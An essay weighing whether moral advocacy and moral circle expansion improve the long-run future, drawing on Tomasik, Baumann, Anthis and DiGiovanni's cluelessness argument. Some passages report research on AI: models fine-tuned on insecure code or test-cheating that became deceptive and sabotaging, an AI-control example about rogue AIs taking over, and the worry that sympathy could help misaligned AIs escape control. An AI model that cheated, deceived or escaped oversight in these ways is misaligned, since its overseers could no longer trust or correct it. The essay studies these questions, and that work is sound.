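Whether a campaign is more likely to help than to harm depends on what has to happen for it to lead to a better future. Brian Tomasik made an influential case for such campaigns in an April 2013 essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He argued that spreading one's values is often more important than preventing human extinction.

His example is a utilitarian called Bob, whose ideal future is full of "utilitronium", matter that produces as much happiness as possible. Most people find this prospect pointless or even frightening. Suppose that *N* people compete to shape the future and *U* of them share Bob's ideal. If humanity settles space with probability *P*, and each competitor has the same chance of deciding what happens, the expected value of the future by Bob's standard is

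*P* × *U*/*N*,

where a universe full of utilitronium counts as 1 and any other as roughly 0.

Preventing extinction raises *P* and persuasion raises *U*, so Bob should work on whichever he can raise by the larger percentage. Tomasik guessed that an organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to improve humanity's chances by 0.1 per cent. The same money might increase the number of people who want utilitronium by 1 to 10 per cent, because there are so few of them. This advantage disappears as a value becomes popular. If 50 million of 500 million competitors already shared Bob's ideal, 50,000 converts would increase their number by only 0.1 per cent.

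Futures without utilitronium may also be worth something to Bob. If only 5,000 of the 500 million competitors agree with him and an ordinary future is worth one ten-thousandth of his ideal, most of the value he can expect comes from futures that other people choose. Preventing extinction is then 11 times as valuable as the simple formula implies. Tomasik thought persuasion would still be more valuable, since 50 converts would increase Bob's side by 1 per cent.

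MacAskill likewise calculated that there was more to gain from improving the future than from making survival more likely. But Bob can't infer from the size of the possible gain whether his campaign will produce one. Tomasik considered that people might drift back to their old values, but he left out the possibility that a campaign reduces *U*.

### Competing for shares of the future

Tomasik later added a note to the Reducing Suffering essay saying that he disagrees with it insofar as it encourages "defection on multi-agent prisoner's dilemmas". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but if everyone acts selfishly, all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He says a response by the AI researcher Paul Christiano changed his mind.

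In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) argued that changing long-term social values was probably not a reasonable goal. He considered it far-fetched, but his main objection was that it would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. If rival groups respond to each other by promoting their own values, they all spend money and their shares of support stay the same. They could have spent that money on something most value systems favour, such as avoiding a catastrophe. Christiano also doubted that the gains would last, and guessed that convincing another 10 per cent of the world to share his values would increase the value of the future by less than 1 per cent through its effect on far-future values.

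*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes two groups racing to build the first AGI and impose their values with it. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to reduce suffering in the wild, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, and to keep some of every species. Each side might value that guaranteed outcome at 60.

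Groups that expect to compromise still have a reason to recruit supporters. Tomasik thinks a bargain will reflect each side's chance of winning a fight, so a group that grows can demand more. He therefore would not make early concessions on behalf of the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering, which is small but might grow much larger.

Tomasik also distinguishes between kinds of persuasion. An activist who changes people's minds about the death penalty with evidence and arguments does them a service if they welcome debate, even if other activists are persuading people of the opposite. Smears and manipulative images harm people who would not want their values changed that way. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2008 that charities for and against gun control should take the part of their budgets that only offsets the other side's spending and give it to a cause they both support. Tomasik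 had not heard of any organisation that does this, and suspects that each side may believe it persuades more people per dollar.

Baumann replies to Christiano that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites. Nobody wants to minimise everyone's total welfare, for instance. He adds that the zero-sum objection is similar to the objection that campaigns provoke opposition, so a critic should not count both. By the campaigner's own standard, an equally strong rival campaign cancels the effect, so the effort is wasted but not harmful. It does harm only if the opposition gains more than the campaign does.

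The campaigner's standard might also be wrong. Someone who has thought about their values more carefully than 99.9 per cent of humanity is still one of about 8 million such people, many of whom disagree with each other. Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and autonomy, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that these goods are useful for many different goals. Agreement about them is therefore weak evidence of what people will want once they have plenty of all three.

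### Three assumptions

According to Baumann, the long-run case for moral advocacy assumes that advocating a value increases the number of people who hold it, that better values lead to better actions, and that human values have more than a negligible influence on the future. He thinks this case is unusually robust because it requires no detailed forecast, whereas work on AI risk assumes that AI will be a pivotal technology. But each assumption covers many events and can be false for many reasons.

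The three assumptions are that a campaign increases the number of people who hold a value (persuasion), that those people act on it in ways that make things better (action), and that their actions affect the long run (influence). A failure of persuasion can reverse the intended effect, because a campaign may provoke an opposing movement that wins over more people than the campaign does, leaving fewer people who hold the value. The effect is also reversed if the people who adopt the value act on it in ways that make things worse. A failure of influence only shrinks the long-run effect, reducing it to nothing if, for instance, an uncontrolled AI or ruthless competition determines what happens.

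Let *a* be the probability that persuasion works and *b* the probability that action does. Suppose that a failure of either reverses the effect without changing its size, and that the failures are independent. Each link then multiplies the effect by 1 if it works and by −1 if it fails, which comes to 2*a* − 1 and 2*b* − 1 on average. If influence holds with probability *c*, the expected effect is proportional to

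*c*(2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

If *c* is 1, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.7, the result is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Someone can be fairly confident about both links and still expect only about a quarter of the effect the campaign would have if both were certain. Reducing *c* to 0.1 reduces the result to 0.024, which is still positive. The table shows the results for other probabilities.

| | *b* = 0.45 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 0.9 |
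|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.6 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| *a* = 0.8 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| *a* = 0.95 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

If *b* is below 0.5, a more persuasive campaign does more harm, so testing leaflets until they win more converts is the wrong way to improve it. If *a* is 0.8 but the evidence only narrows *b* to between 0.45 and 0.7, the effect ranges from −0.06 to 0.24. For the campaign in the earlier example, with its long-run effect of 1,000 units, that means between 60 units of harm and 240 units of good.

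A campaign can also promote a bad value, as in the earlier formula for *p*. If the campaigner is 90 per cent confident in the value, the 0.24 falls to 0.24 × 0.8, or about 0.19.

### What the two-link model leaves out

Many failures do nothing instead of reversing the effect. If persuasion works with probability 0.5, backfires with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nobody's mind, the factor is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, the same as for *a* = 0.7. The factor depends on the gap between the chances of success and backfire, so a campaigner who expects mostly to fail can still expect to do good.

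Backfires may also differ in size from successes. If a backfire is four times as large as a success, a campaign with *a* = 0.8 has an expected effect of zero. One of Baumann's own arguments suggests that backfires might be somewhat larger. He thinks a little concern can prevent much suffering, since laws that require basic welfare standards and stunning before slaughter do so even in a society that cares little about farmed animals. But if the first few people who care achieve the most, losing some supporters does more harm than gaining the same number does good. Suppose that 10 per cent of people care about some group of animals, and that the benefit to the animals grows with the square root of this share. Raising the share to 15 per cent adds 0.07 to the benefit and lowering it to 5 per cent subtracts 0.09, so *a* must be about 0.57 for the campaign to break even.

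The assumption that the links are independent matters even more. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.7 again, the expected effect can be as high as 0.8 if the links tend to succeed or fail together, and as low as 0 if they tend to fail separately. The lower end is a serious possibility because the messages that spread most easily are often crude. A campaign with pictures of pandas will win more supporters than one about parasites and starvation, but it is less likely to teach them what most wild animals need.

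Finally, influence can change the sign of the effect if it depends on the other links. Imagine two equally likely futures, one where large democracies make the important decisions and one where a few people with powerful AI do. Suppose *a* is 0.8 in both, while *b* is 0.8 in the democratic future and 0.4 in the other. If values matter equally in both futures, the effect is 0.12. But if democracies keep changing their values, so that the campaign only matters where a few people are in control, the effect is −0.06. Campaigners should therefore ask how a value would work in the circumstances where it would last.

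### Opposition

The Westboro Baptist Church, a small American congregation known for its hostile protests against gay people, may have created more activists for gay rights than against them. Baumann mentions this possibility as a reason to think that values return to an equilibrium after a campaign disturbs it, but he replies that campaigns for compassion are less provocative. Many people disagree that animals matter as much as humans, but no movement promotes the opposite view.

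Anthis (2018), in an essay for the Sentience Institute, a research organisation he co-founded, similarly writes that he has never heard anyone object that they like to keep their moral circle small. He thinks few people hold narrow concern as a deep value, the way they hold a religion or love their family, and that most would not mind changing it. But he accepts that a confrontational protest could put people off.

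Farming interests and politicians who defend local traditions can organise against animal advocacy without wanting animals to suffer, though. Several American states have passed laws against secretly filming on farms, and in 2024 Florida and Alabama banned the sale of meat grown from animal cells. Anthis and Paez also cite research that links right-wing authoritarianism to seeing vegetarianism as a threat. If concern for animals became identified with one political party, a campaign could gain supporters in that party while making the other more hostile.

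The best evidence on whether a campaign causes a backlash would come from comparing public opinion in places with and without the campaign, including among people it never contacted. Few of the persuasion experiments described earlier could detect a backlash, since they mostly compare people who heard the message with people who did not. A campaign that persuades voters at their doors can still anger people who see it on television. Baumann's claim that careful advocacy rarely provokes strong opposition is plausible for small campaigns, but success makes a campaign more visible and gives its opponents more to lose.

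### Compassion for wild animals

Baumann suggests a possible counterexample to the assumption that better values lead to better actions: many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness. Many wild animals have large numbers of young, most of which soon starve or are killed by disease or predators. If these short lives contain more suffering than happiness, protecting a habitat may allow that suffering to continue.

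Magnus Vinding's *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* quotes Tomasik's warning that more compassion by itself could do harm, because most people who care about wild animals conclude that we should preserve their habitats. Someone who values the freedom of wild animals might even want to reproduce ecosystems on other planets or inside computers, including the predation.

Anthis and Paez estimate that there are over 100 billion domestic animals, perhaps trillions of wild birds and mammals, and more than 10¹⁸ tiny animals such as insects. If an insect's welfare counts for a millionth as much as a chicken's, the insects together count for as much as a trillion chickens, about ten times the number of domestic animals. If it counts for a hundred-millionth as much, they count for as much as 10 billion chickens, about a tenth of the number of domestic animals. Nobody knows which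 weight is closer to the truth, or whether insects feel anything.

People who care about wild animals disagree about whether humans should intervene in nature. Anthis and Paez describe utilitarian, Kantian and other arguments for helping animals in the wild. Some philosophers regard wild animals as sovereign communities in which humans should not generally intervene. Anthis and Paez reply to the worry about wilderness that an expanded moral circle would at least make a decision not to intervene more considerate of the animals. That would improve how people decide, but the animals would suffer as much as before.

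Campaigners could respond by promoting concern about suffering itself, instead of a general love of animals. Tomasik warns about compassion without this focus. The narrower message is meant to raise *b*, but it might appeal to fewer people and so lower *a*. Raising *b* from 0.45 to 0.7 would turn a harmful campaign into a beneficial one as long as *a* stayed above one half. Campaigners would also have to be right that life in the wild is mostly bad. If most wild animals have lives worth living, the nature lovers are already doing good and the more focused campaign would do harm.

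### Fewer cows, more chickens

Campaigns can also move people from eating large animals to eating small ones. A beef cow yields roughly 200 kilograms of meat and a chicken about 2, so someone who eats 20 kilograms of beef a year and no other meat uses a tenth of a cow. If a campaign persuades them to replace it with 5 kilograms of chicken and 15 of beans, they eat 75 per cent less meat but use 2.5 animals a year instead of 0.1. Counting how long the animals live narrows the gap but does not reverse it. A tenth of a beef cow's life of about 18 months is less than two months, while 2.5 chickens living six weeks each add up to about three and a half. Most of the chickens also spend those weeks in crowded sheds.

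Whether people make this switch depends on the message. Climate campaigns give them a reason to avoid beef first, because cattle emit so much methane, while campaigns about suffering give them a reason to avoid chicken first. The risk is greatest if people care most about the animals that seem most like us. Anthis and Paez expect concern to spread unevenly in this way, and note that many Westerners are repelled by eating dogs but hardly discuss the welfare of fish.

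To support their claim that concern for one group makes concern for others easier, they cite studies in which people who discriminate more between species also tend to show more racial prejudice. Both attitudes correlate with social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups. But these studies show only that the attitudes occur together. Convincing someone to care about pigs may not change their preference for hierarchy, which is what would affect how they treat fish or digital minds.

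Attitudes and behaviour can also move in opposite directions. Anthis and Paez say that the circle of beings people claim to care about seems to be widening in some societies, while the circle implied by their choices has clearly narrowed if you count the animals on factory farms. Vinding, in *We Should Expect to Be Extremely Biased About Speciesism*, reports that about 58 per cent of Americans believe the animals they eat are treated well, and that people who try to avoid factory-farmed meat often fail. These people mean well but act much as they did before, so their failures mostly waste a campaign's effort rather than reverse its effect.

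 These people mean well but act much as they did before, so their failures mostly waste the campaign's effort instead of reversing its effect.

Eating less meat also affects wild animals, because farms take up land where many insects and other small animals would otherwise live. If those animals mostly suffer, abandoning farmland could add to the suffering. Vinding reports that Tomasik, whose analyses take this possibility into account, still recommends avoiding virtually all animal products. That is somewhat reassuring, but Tomasik already puts great weight on suffering in the wild, and his result depends on how much insects count.

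### Values that arrive slightly wrong

People can adopt a value in a form its promoters didn't intend. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* gives the example of Susan, who believes that animals' interests matter but also that existing is always better than not existing. She therefore supports factory farming, because it brings many animals into existence. Her moral circle is as wide as campaigners want, but more people like her would mean more factory farms.

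Mistakes like Susan's do less damage if people can correct them. The essay suggests that future decision-makers will know more about which beings are sentient and what makes them suffer, so a campaign that spreads concern along with some factual errors might still do good in the long run. But Susan's mistake is about value, and no discovery about chickens would refute it. The essay offers only a tentative hope that such moral views will improve, provided nobody locks them in.

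Moral circle expansion can also go too far. Under Anthis and Paez's definition, the beings who receive more consideration need not deserve it. The definition also counts only additions, so a society that began to consider 200 individuals and stopped considering 1,000 others would still have expanded its circle. Anthis and Paez imagine a community that extends concern to a much larger group and divides its limited resources accordingly. If only the original members mattered, the community has wronged them by leaving them much worse off.

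People could lose far more by sharing resources with digital minds than with animals, because anyone with enough computers can copy a program. If 10 people share 100 units of resources equally with 990 programs, each person's share falls from 10 units to 0.1. Sharing this way would be a terrible mistake if the programs feel nothing.

Anthis and Paez reply that we should choose the policy with the highest expected choice-worthiness, which means weighting a policy's value under each moral theory by how likely we think the theory is to be true. If someone gives a 20 per cent chance to a theory on which including insects is worth 100 units, and an 80 per cent chance to one on which it is worth −10, the expected value of including them is 20 − 8 = 12 units. However, similar arithmetic could favour including bacteria, if their inclusion had a high enough value under a theory with a tiny chance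 of being true. Anthis and Paez avoid this partly by limiting their proposal to sentient beings, whose claim to some consideration is widely plausible.

They also argue that excluding beings who matter has been a far more common mistake than including beings who do not. That is true by present standards, but any society that judges the past by its own moral circle will mostly find exclusions. Some earlier circles included gods and ancestors, and some societies killed people to satisfy their gods. If those gods did not exist, the killings were a harm that came from drawing the circle too widely.

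### Threats against people who care

Concern for a group of beings gives others a reason to threaten that group, because a threat works only on someone who cares about the victims. Anthis includes threats among the reasons why powerful beings might cause suffering in the far future, for example by creating and torturing minds that a rival cares about. Such threats become more effective as people care more about digital minds.

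Concern also prevents suffering caused by neglect or exploitation. Anthis mentions sentient programs that future societies might use as labourers, in experiments or for entertainment, and a society that cared about them would presumably restrict these uses. Threats cause suffering only when someone carries them out, and they might be rare if people who care can show that they never give in, since a threat that gains nothing is not worth making. A campaign could promote this resolve along with compassion.

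These replies reduce the chance of harm more than its possible size. Someone who makes a threat chooses whatever the victim would find worst, whereas an employer who mistreats digital workers causes suffering as a by-product. Anthis thinks moral circle expansion has roughly twice the range of possible outcomes as work that only prevents extinction, because it could make the difference between the worst futures and the best, instead of between nothing and a good future. That wider range makes the campaign more valuable if its overall effect is good, and more dangerous if threats or other backfires make the effect bad.

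### Training AI systems to hold chosen values

Developers who choose the values of an AI system do not need to win anyone over, but the system may learn something other than what they meant to teach. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of answers to programming requests that contained security flaws and did not mention them. On a set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. When the examples instead showed users asking for insecure code to teach a class, the same flaws had no such effect. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work. Telling the models during training that cheating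 was acceptable largely prevented this. Both experiments suggest that a model can draw broad conclusions about how to behave from narrow examples. Good examples might therefore also have broad effects, but a developer who gets a small detail wrong could change far more than that detail. Developers can at least test a system before releasing it, which no one can do with a generation of people, but every copy will share any fault that the tests miss.

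### Fixing an error too early

Locking in values would also preserve any errors in them. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* concludes that the people who build AGI should try to make the future great on its own terms, "without locking in the particular moral opinions of humanity today".

 

The same warning applies to the opinions of any one company, government or nation, and to campaigners who hope to reach the people who design AI systems shortly before a lock-in.

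Holding back is also risky, because someone may lock in the old values in the meantime. An AI system that faithfully serves people who care nothing for fish would preserve their indifference. Anthis considers moral circle expansion urgent for this reason.

Whether to fix a new value permanently now or wait for more debate depends partly on how confident a campaigner is in the value and how likely someone else is to fix the old values first. Suppose the campaigner is 80 per cent confident, and that fixing the new value is worth 1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong, and 0 if the old values stay. Fixing it now is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a generation of debate would expose a mistaken value half the time, waiting is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. But if the chance that someone else fixes the old values during that generation exceeds about 14 per cent, waiting is worth less than acting now. With 95 per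 cent confidence in the new value, the threshold is under 3 per cent.

Debate may be worse at finding mistakes than this calculation assumes. Baumann notes that the values people endorse after reflection often depend on the values they encountered first or on the values of people they respect. A campaign that reaches people early could therefore shape the debate that is supposed to correct it, and a generation that grew up with a mistaken value might examine it carefully and still endorse it.

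## Effects that nobody has thought of

Campaigners can name and try to weigh dangers such as a backlash, a distorted message or a threat against digital minds. A campaign may also have effects that nobody has thought of. An English abolitionist in 1787 might have worried about the price of sugar, but would hardly have worried about forced rubber collection in the Congo a century later.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that such gaps in our knowledge leave us with no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. He made the case in four posts in 2025, and the most detailed part is in the third, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025).

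### Two kinds of unawareness

Unawareness takes two forms. Some outcomes never occur to us, and we think of others only in terms too broad for us to say how good they would be. For instance, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers both a world in which the AI fills all reachable space with paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1 per cent of that space. "People care more about animals" covers both a future without factory farms and one in which people recreate wild ecosystems, including predators, on other planets.

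DiGiovanni holds that this differs from ordinary uncertainty. Someone betting on a horse race doesn't know which horse will win, but can list the runners and say what each result would pay. For an impartial altruist, who counts everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live, the value of an outcome like "people care more about animals" depends on details that the description leaves out, so there is no single value to put into the expected-value sum.

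Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2025 that unawareness is no deeper a problem for expected value than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases we lack information but can still weigh the possibilities against each other. They have a point, since everyday descriptions of outcomes are coarse too. "Rain" covers both drizzle and a flood, yet people can decide whether to carry an umbrella because they know roughly how often each occurs. A coarse description is a problem only when we have no such grounds for weighting the cases it covers. DiGiovanni therefore has to show that our grounds for weighting outcomes are too poor when we judge total consequences.

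### Three premises and a conclusion

In June 2026 DiGiovanni restated the argument in a post that shares its title, *Cluelessness*, with Greaves's paper. The post was the set text for an essay competition, whose rules Tremlett and Aldred (2026) set out in *Announcing*. It concerns impartial preferences, meaning preferences for one action over another because of their total consequences for everyone. The argument runs as follows:

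1. *Normative premise.* To justify an impartial preference for A over B, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up every possible consequence of both, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A looks good by some rule of thumb.
2. *Conceptual premise.* If we understand the consequences coarsely enough, we have no grounds for expecting this idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. We should then neither assign precise expected values nor force ourselves to make a best guess.
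3. *Empirical premise.* Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.
4. *Conclusion.* We are not justified in having an impartial preference for any action over any other.

The normative premise uses "expect" in a deliberately loose sense. We need an overall weighing of the consequences that favours A, but we don't have to know what the idealised self would conclude or attach numbers to it.

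The conclusion does not imply that nothing matters. DiGiovanni says that rules such as honesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide us. Someone who campaigns against cages because hens are suffering in them today still has that reason to campaign. The argument casts doubt only on a further reason, its expected effect on the far future, which makes the campaign a value intervention.

### An interval in place of a number

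If we cannot value outcomes precisely, we need a replacement for expected value. DiGiovanni proposes one he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value. It starts with a list of every hypothesis about the future we can think of, plus a "catch-all" for every possible world the list leaves out. We then write several more specific versions of each hypothesis and assign a value to each version.

Since we can't say precisely how likely the versions of an AI takeover are, we use a set of probability distributions instead of one, as with imprecise credences. Suppose the paperclip world is worth 0 and the world in which humans keep 1 per cent is worth 10. If their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the takeover has an expected value of 2. If the probabilities are reversed, it has an expected value of 8. If every weighting in between is also reasonable, the expected value ranges from 2 to 8.

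DiGiovanni counts one strategy as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution, as maximality does. He refuses to average the distributions because the weights would be as arbitrary as the single number he set out to avoid. He thinks the evidence doesn't determine a single value, so the interval doesn't contain a true one that more thought would reveal.

This way of comparing strategies has odd results. Suppose a cautious project is worth 1 to 2 units more than doing nothing on every distribution, while the campaign from the earlier example is worth between −99 and 101. The cautious project is better than doing nothing but neither better nor worse than the campaign, so its sure gain over doing nothing is no reason to choose it over the campaign.

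A good project can also have an uncertain net value if it displaces a doubtful one. If a new project does 5 units of good but draws away the volunteers who would have run the campaign, its net value is 5 minus the campaign's value, so the net value could be anywhere from −96 to 104.

The catch-all is the hardest part to estimate, because the considerations we have noticed may not be typical of those we have missed. People tend to think of reasons that support their own inclination, whether that is to act or to be cautious. DiGiovanni adds that what occurs to us depends on our interests, the people we talk to and the history of our intellectual community. Suppose a campaigner has thought of ten equally weighty considerations, and seven favour the campaign. If favourable considerations are three times as likely to occur to her as unfavourable ones, the true ratio is 7 to 9, and most of what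 she has missed counts against the campaign. To correct for this, she would need to know how skewed her sample is, but she can't measure that without knowing what she missed.

### The AI control example

DiGiovanni applies the method to work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems doing serious harm even if they have bad aims. He assumes the work matters mainly because it changes which of four kinds of future locks in. To get its net effect, he multiplies the change in each future's probability by that future's value and adds up the four results. These are his ranges, with the changes in probability in percentage points and the values on a scale that puts the rogue AI future between 0 and 1.

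| Future that locks in | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AIs settle space with their own values | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Relatively benevolent humans do | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans do | whatever balances the others | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else (the catch-all) | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

Research on controlling AI might make a rogue AI more likely, by making companies complacent or by speeding up AI development. It could also affect the race to build AI in ways that lead to a war with new weapons, which falls under the catch-all. As for how good each outcome would be, humans might reflect less than AIs before fixing their values, or cooperate less well. If nobody from Earth settles space, aliens might, and their civilisation could be better or worse than ours.

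He then picks three pairs of cases from within these ranges. In the best-looking case, control work cuts the probability of the rogue future by 2 points. Of these, 1 point goes to benevolent humans, 0.1 to malevolent humans and 0.9 to the catch-all. With values of 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the net effect is

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

The table shows how a change in the assumptions reverses the sign in each pair.

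| Assumption that changes | Net effect before | Net effect after |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the benevolent human future: from 2 to 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Effect on the probability of a rogue AI: from −0.5 to +0.5 points, at the expense of the catch-all | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Probability gained by benevolent humans: from 0.2 to 0.04 points, with the rest going to the catch-all | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

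The top pair breaks even when the benevolent human future is worth 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue AI future. A smaller advantage isn't enough, because only half of the probability taken from rogue AIs goes to benevolent humans. DiGiovanni calls this a failure of outcome robustness, meaning it is unclear whether the targeted change is good. The other two pairs are failures of implementation robustness, because the work may push its target the wrong way or have side effects that outweigh the benefit. DiGiovanni credits the distinction to Anni Leskelä.

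He says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air" on purpose, because he thinks we have no reason to adopt narrower ranges. The example proves that the sign is indeterminate if the ranges are this wide, but not that they should be this wide. Someone with good grounds for valuing the benevolent human future at 1.5 or more could dismiss the top pair. They would still have to deal with the bottom pair, where human control is six times as good as rogue AI and a shift of 0.16 percentage points reverses the result.

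### Advocacy for digital minds

DiGiovanni's example, advocacy for the welfare of digital minds, is in effect a value intervention. It could prevent atrocities against sentient AI systems and encourage humans and AIs to cooperate. But it could also win public sympathy for misaligned AIs, which would make it easier for them to escape control and take over.

It is hard to settle the balance by dividing the future into finer categories, such as by how easily sentience can be detected or how much sympathy the public already has for AIs. The number of categories doubles with every yes-or-no question, so ten questions produce 1,024 categories. DiGiovanni adds that the balance remains unclear even within a single category. Suppose sentience is hard to detect, most people want strict control of AIs unless they come to see them as persons, and misaligned AIs cooperate more with those who treat them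 well. We still wouldn't know how much more they cooperate, or whether a very powerful AI would cooperate at all.

An illustrative calculation shows how precise the estimates would have to be. Suppose a future under human control is worth 1, or 1.4 if people treat digital minds well, a future under rogue AI is worth 0.3, and humans keep control with probability 0.8. A campaign that makes good treatment half a percentage point more likely then adds 0.8 × 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.0016 to the expected value of the future. Each percentage point of extra takeover risk subtracts about 0.007, so an increase of 0.23 points cancels the gain. Nobody can measure a campaign's effect on the risk of an unprecedented event to within a quarter of a point, and the calculation includes only these two known effects.

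A campaign for farmed animals faces the same two problems. The first is outcome robustness, or whether a society that cares more about animals would be better, which corresponds to *q* in the earlier formula for a campaign's chance of doing good. The second is implementation robustness, or whether the campaign makes such a society more likely, which corresponds to *r*. The formula understated the difficulty because it had no term for side effects on anything other than the values that prevail.

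### Whether unknown effects cancel

MacAskill and Nate Soares have both suggested that, if we don't know whether the unknown effects are good or bad on balance, we should expect the good and bad ones to cancel. DiGiovanni replies in his *Cluelessness* post that not knowing this is not evidence that they cancel. Each new consequence we discover should change our view of those still undiscovered, and then we can no longer expect the good and bad ones to cancel.

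Commenting on Tremlett and Aldred's announcement, Arepo objected that this only means we should update when we learn something. Effects we still know nothing about can keep an expected value of zero. That seems right for effects such as a few seconds' delay in traffic, which are cases of simple cluelessness.

Someone judging a campaign is in a different position, because the considerations already on the list are evidence about the missing ones. In the example of the ten considerations, the missing ones balance only if favourable considerations were exactly 7/3 times as likely to occur to the campaigner. Zero is therefore only one of many possible estimates of their net effect, and no better supported than nearby ones. But DiGiovanni needs more than the claim that discoveries break the symmetry. If they all pointed the same way, we could revise our estimate. He needs them to point in different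 directions with no clear way to weigh them, and this has to be true of the particular campaign.

### Whether a guess only has to beat chance

Lewis holds that our best guesses about the long run are probably at least slightly better than chance. If so, that slight advantage is enough, since the campaign with a long-run effect of 1,000 units is worth 21 units at *p* = 0.51. In an essay for the competition, Michael Dickens argued similarly that successful forecasters of world politics also face situations that are new in many ways. If their record counts as evidence at all, he sees no barrier to having credences about the far future.

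DiGiovanni grants that near-term forecasting is weak evidence in favour of our guesses. He weighs this against the biases that affect which hypotheses occur to us and the results of explicit models, and thinks the overall balance is ambiguous. An intuitive guess can't settle the question, because it is already one of the considerations being weighed. In an earlier post, *Should you go with your best guess?*, he argued more generally that the case for having determinate beliefs is unconvincing.

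The claim that people can guess better than chance is weakest for those who believe in their own cause. If campaigners always guess that their campaign will do good in the long run, they are right exactly as often as campaigns do good, so their confidence adds nothing to the base rate, which is itself in doubt. A guess is informative only if the same person would have judged some other campaign harmful. Some people do judge some campaigns harmful, as Tomasik did when he warned against promoting compassion without a focus on suffering. DiGiovanni's reply is less convincing against them, though they too have never found out whether they were right.

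Another entry, *The learning trap*, tried to get past the exchange of intuitions by simulating agents that act on precise probabilities alongside agents that keep to the status quo when they can't compare their options. DiGiovanni's general answer to arguments that best guesses lead to better decisions is that they already assume precise probabilities, or a standard of success equivalent to maximising expected value. The same objection can be made to a simulation if its programmer specified how often each kind of consequence occurs, since we don't know those frequencies for the real future.

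### Whether the argument proves too much

We are unaware of many consequences of ordinary decisions too, but we still make them. Halstead made this point against Greaves and Mogensen with the example of refusing to walk blindly into the road, and Richard Ngo has raised a similar objection to DiGiovanni. DiGiovanni replies that ordinary decisions differ from long-run ones in degree. He thinks our beliefs should be imprecise in practically every real situation, but that the imprecision rarely affects a short-term decision. On any reasonable estimate of the danger, Halstead should look before he crosses. Options become incomparable only when their ranking depends on arbitrary choices about how to make our beliefs precise.

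He trusts intuition when we understand the mechanisms well and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. Crossing roads meets both conditions, but he thinks promoting the impartial good meets neither. To promote it in the long run, we would have to understand superintelligent AI, civilisations spread across space and perhaps contact with aliens.

This answer justifies decisions about one's own safety, but it doesn't restore the impartial reasons for everyday kindness. If all pairs of actions are incomparable in their total consequences, pulling a child out of a pond is impartially no better than walking past. DiGiovanni can appeal to compassion as a reason to save the child. But one of the competition's judges told Tremlett that any plausible moral view has to include some limited concern for consequences, since we should save two drowning children instead of one if all else is equal.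 A theory of that limited concern has to avoid leading back to cluelessness, and bracketing is one attempt at such a theory.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the worry with radical scepticism about the external world. If we had to give up every belief that we couldn't prove to a determined sceptic, we would have almost none left. The comparison applies to anyone who rejects a judgment merely because an unknown consideration might overturn it. But DiGiovanni offers positive reasons to expect weighty considerations on both sides. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* asks why we couldn't at least justify learning more, since learning works in much the same way in every field. Further study is also valuable on Lewis's view of fragile credences.

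DiGiovanni gives a case in which learning is not better than doing nothing. Suppose that, without further thought, you would act at some critical moment in a way that is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. More thought would lead you to a project that is clearly better than doing nothing. But that project is still incomparable with what you would otherwise have done, so you have no impartial reason to think more. He concedes that the case is oversimplified, and I think it is a stronger argument against his criterion than against research.

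*The Train to Arbitraryland*, by Jim Buhler, proposes a way to test the claim about degree. It starts with an idealised button that is certain to prevent a catastrophe, where an impartial preference for pressing it seems justified. It then gradually adds uncertainty and risks of backfiring. If the preference becomes arbitrary at some point, we should be able to locate that point and check whether every real choice lies beyond it. Buhler does not claim to have found a real choice that lies before it.

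### Whether better-informed people could leave options unranked

The philosopher Caspar Hare pointed out in 2010 that incomparability conflicts with plausible ideas about deferring to what we would think if we knew more. Imagine two campaigns, X and Y, that you can't compare. Someone puts a cheque for each campaign in a separate envelope, tossing a coin to decide which goes where, then adds a pound for a good cause to the left envelope. Each envelope gives you an even chance of funding either campaign, so you should surely take the left one for the extra pound. But if you opened them, you would find that the left envelope held either X's cheque and a pound or Y's cheque and a pound, with the other campaign's cheque in the right. A pound is too little to settle the comparison, so either way you would have no preference. You therefore prefer the left envelope even though you know in advance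 that you wouldn't if you knew what was in each.

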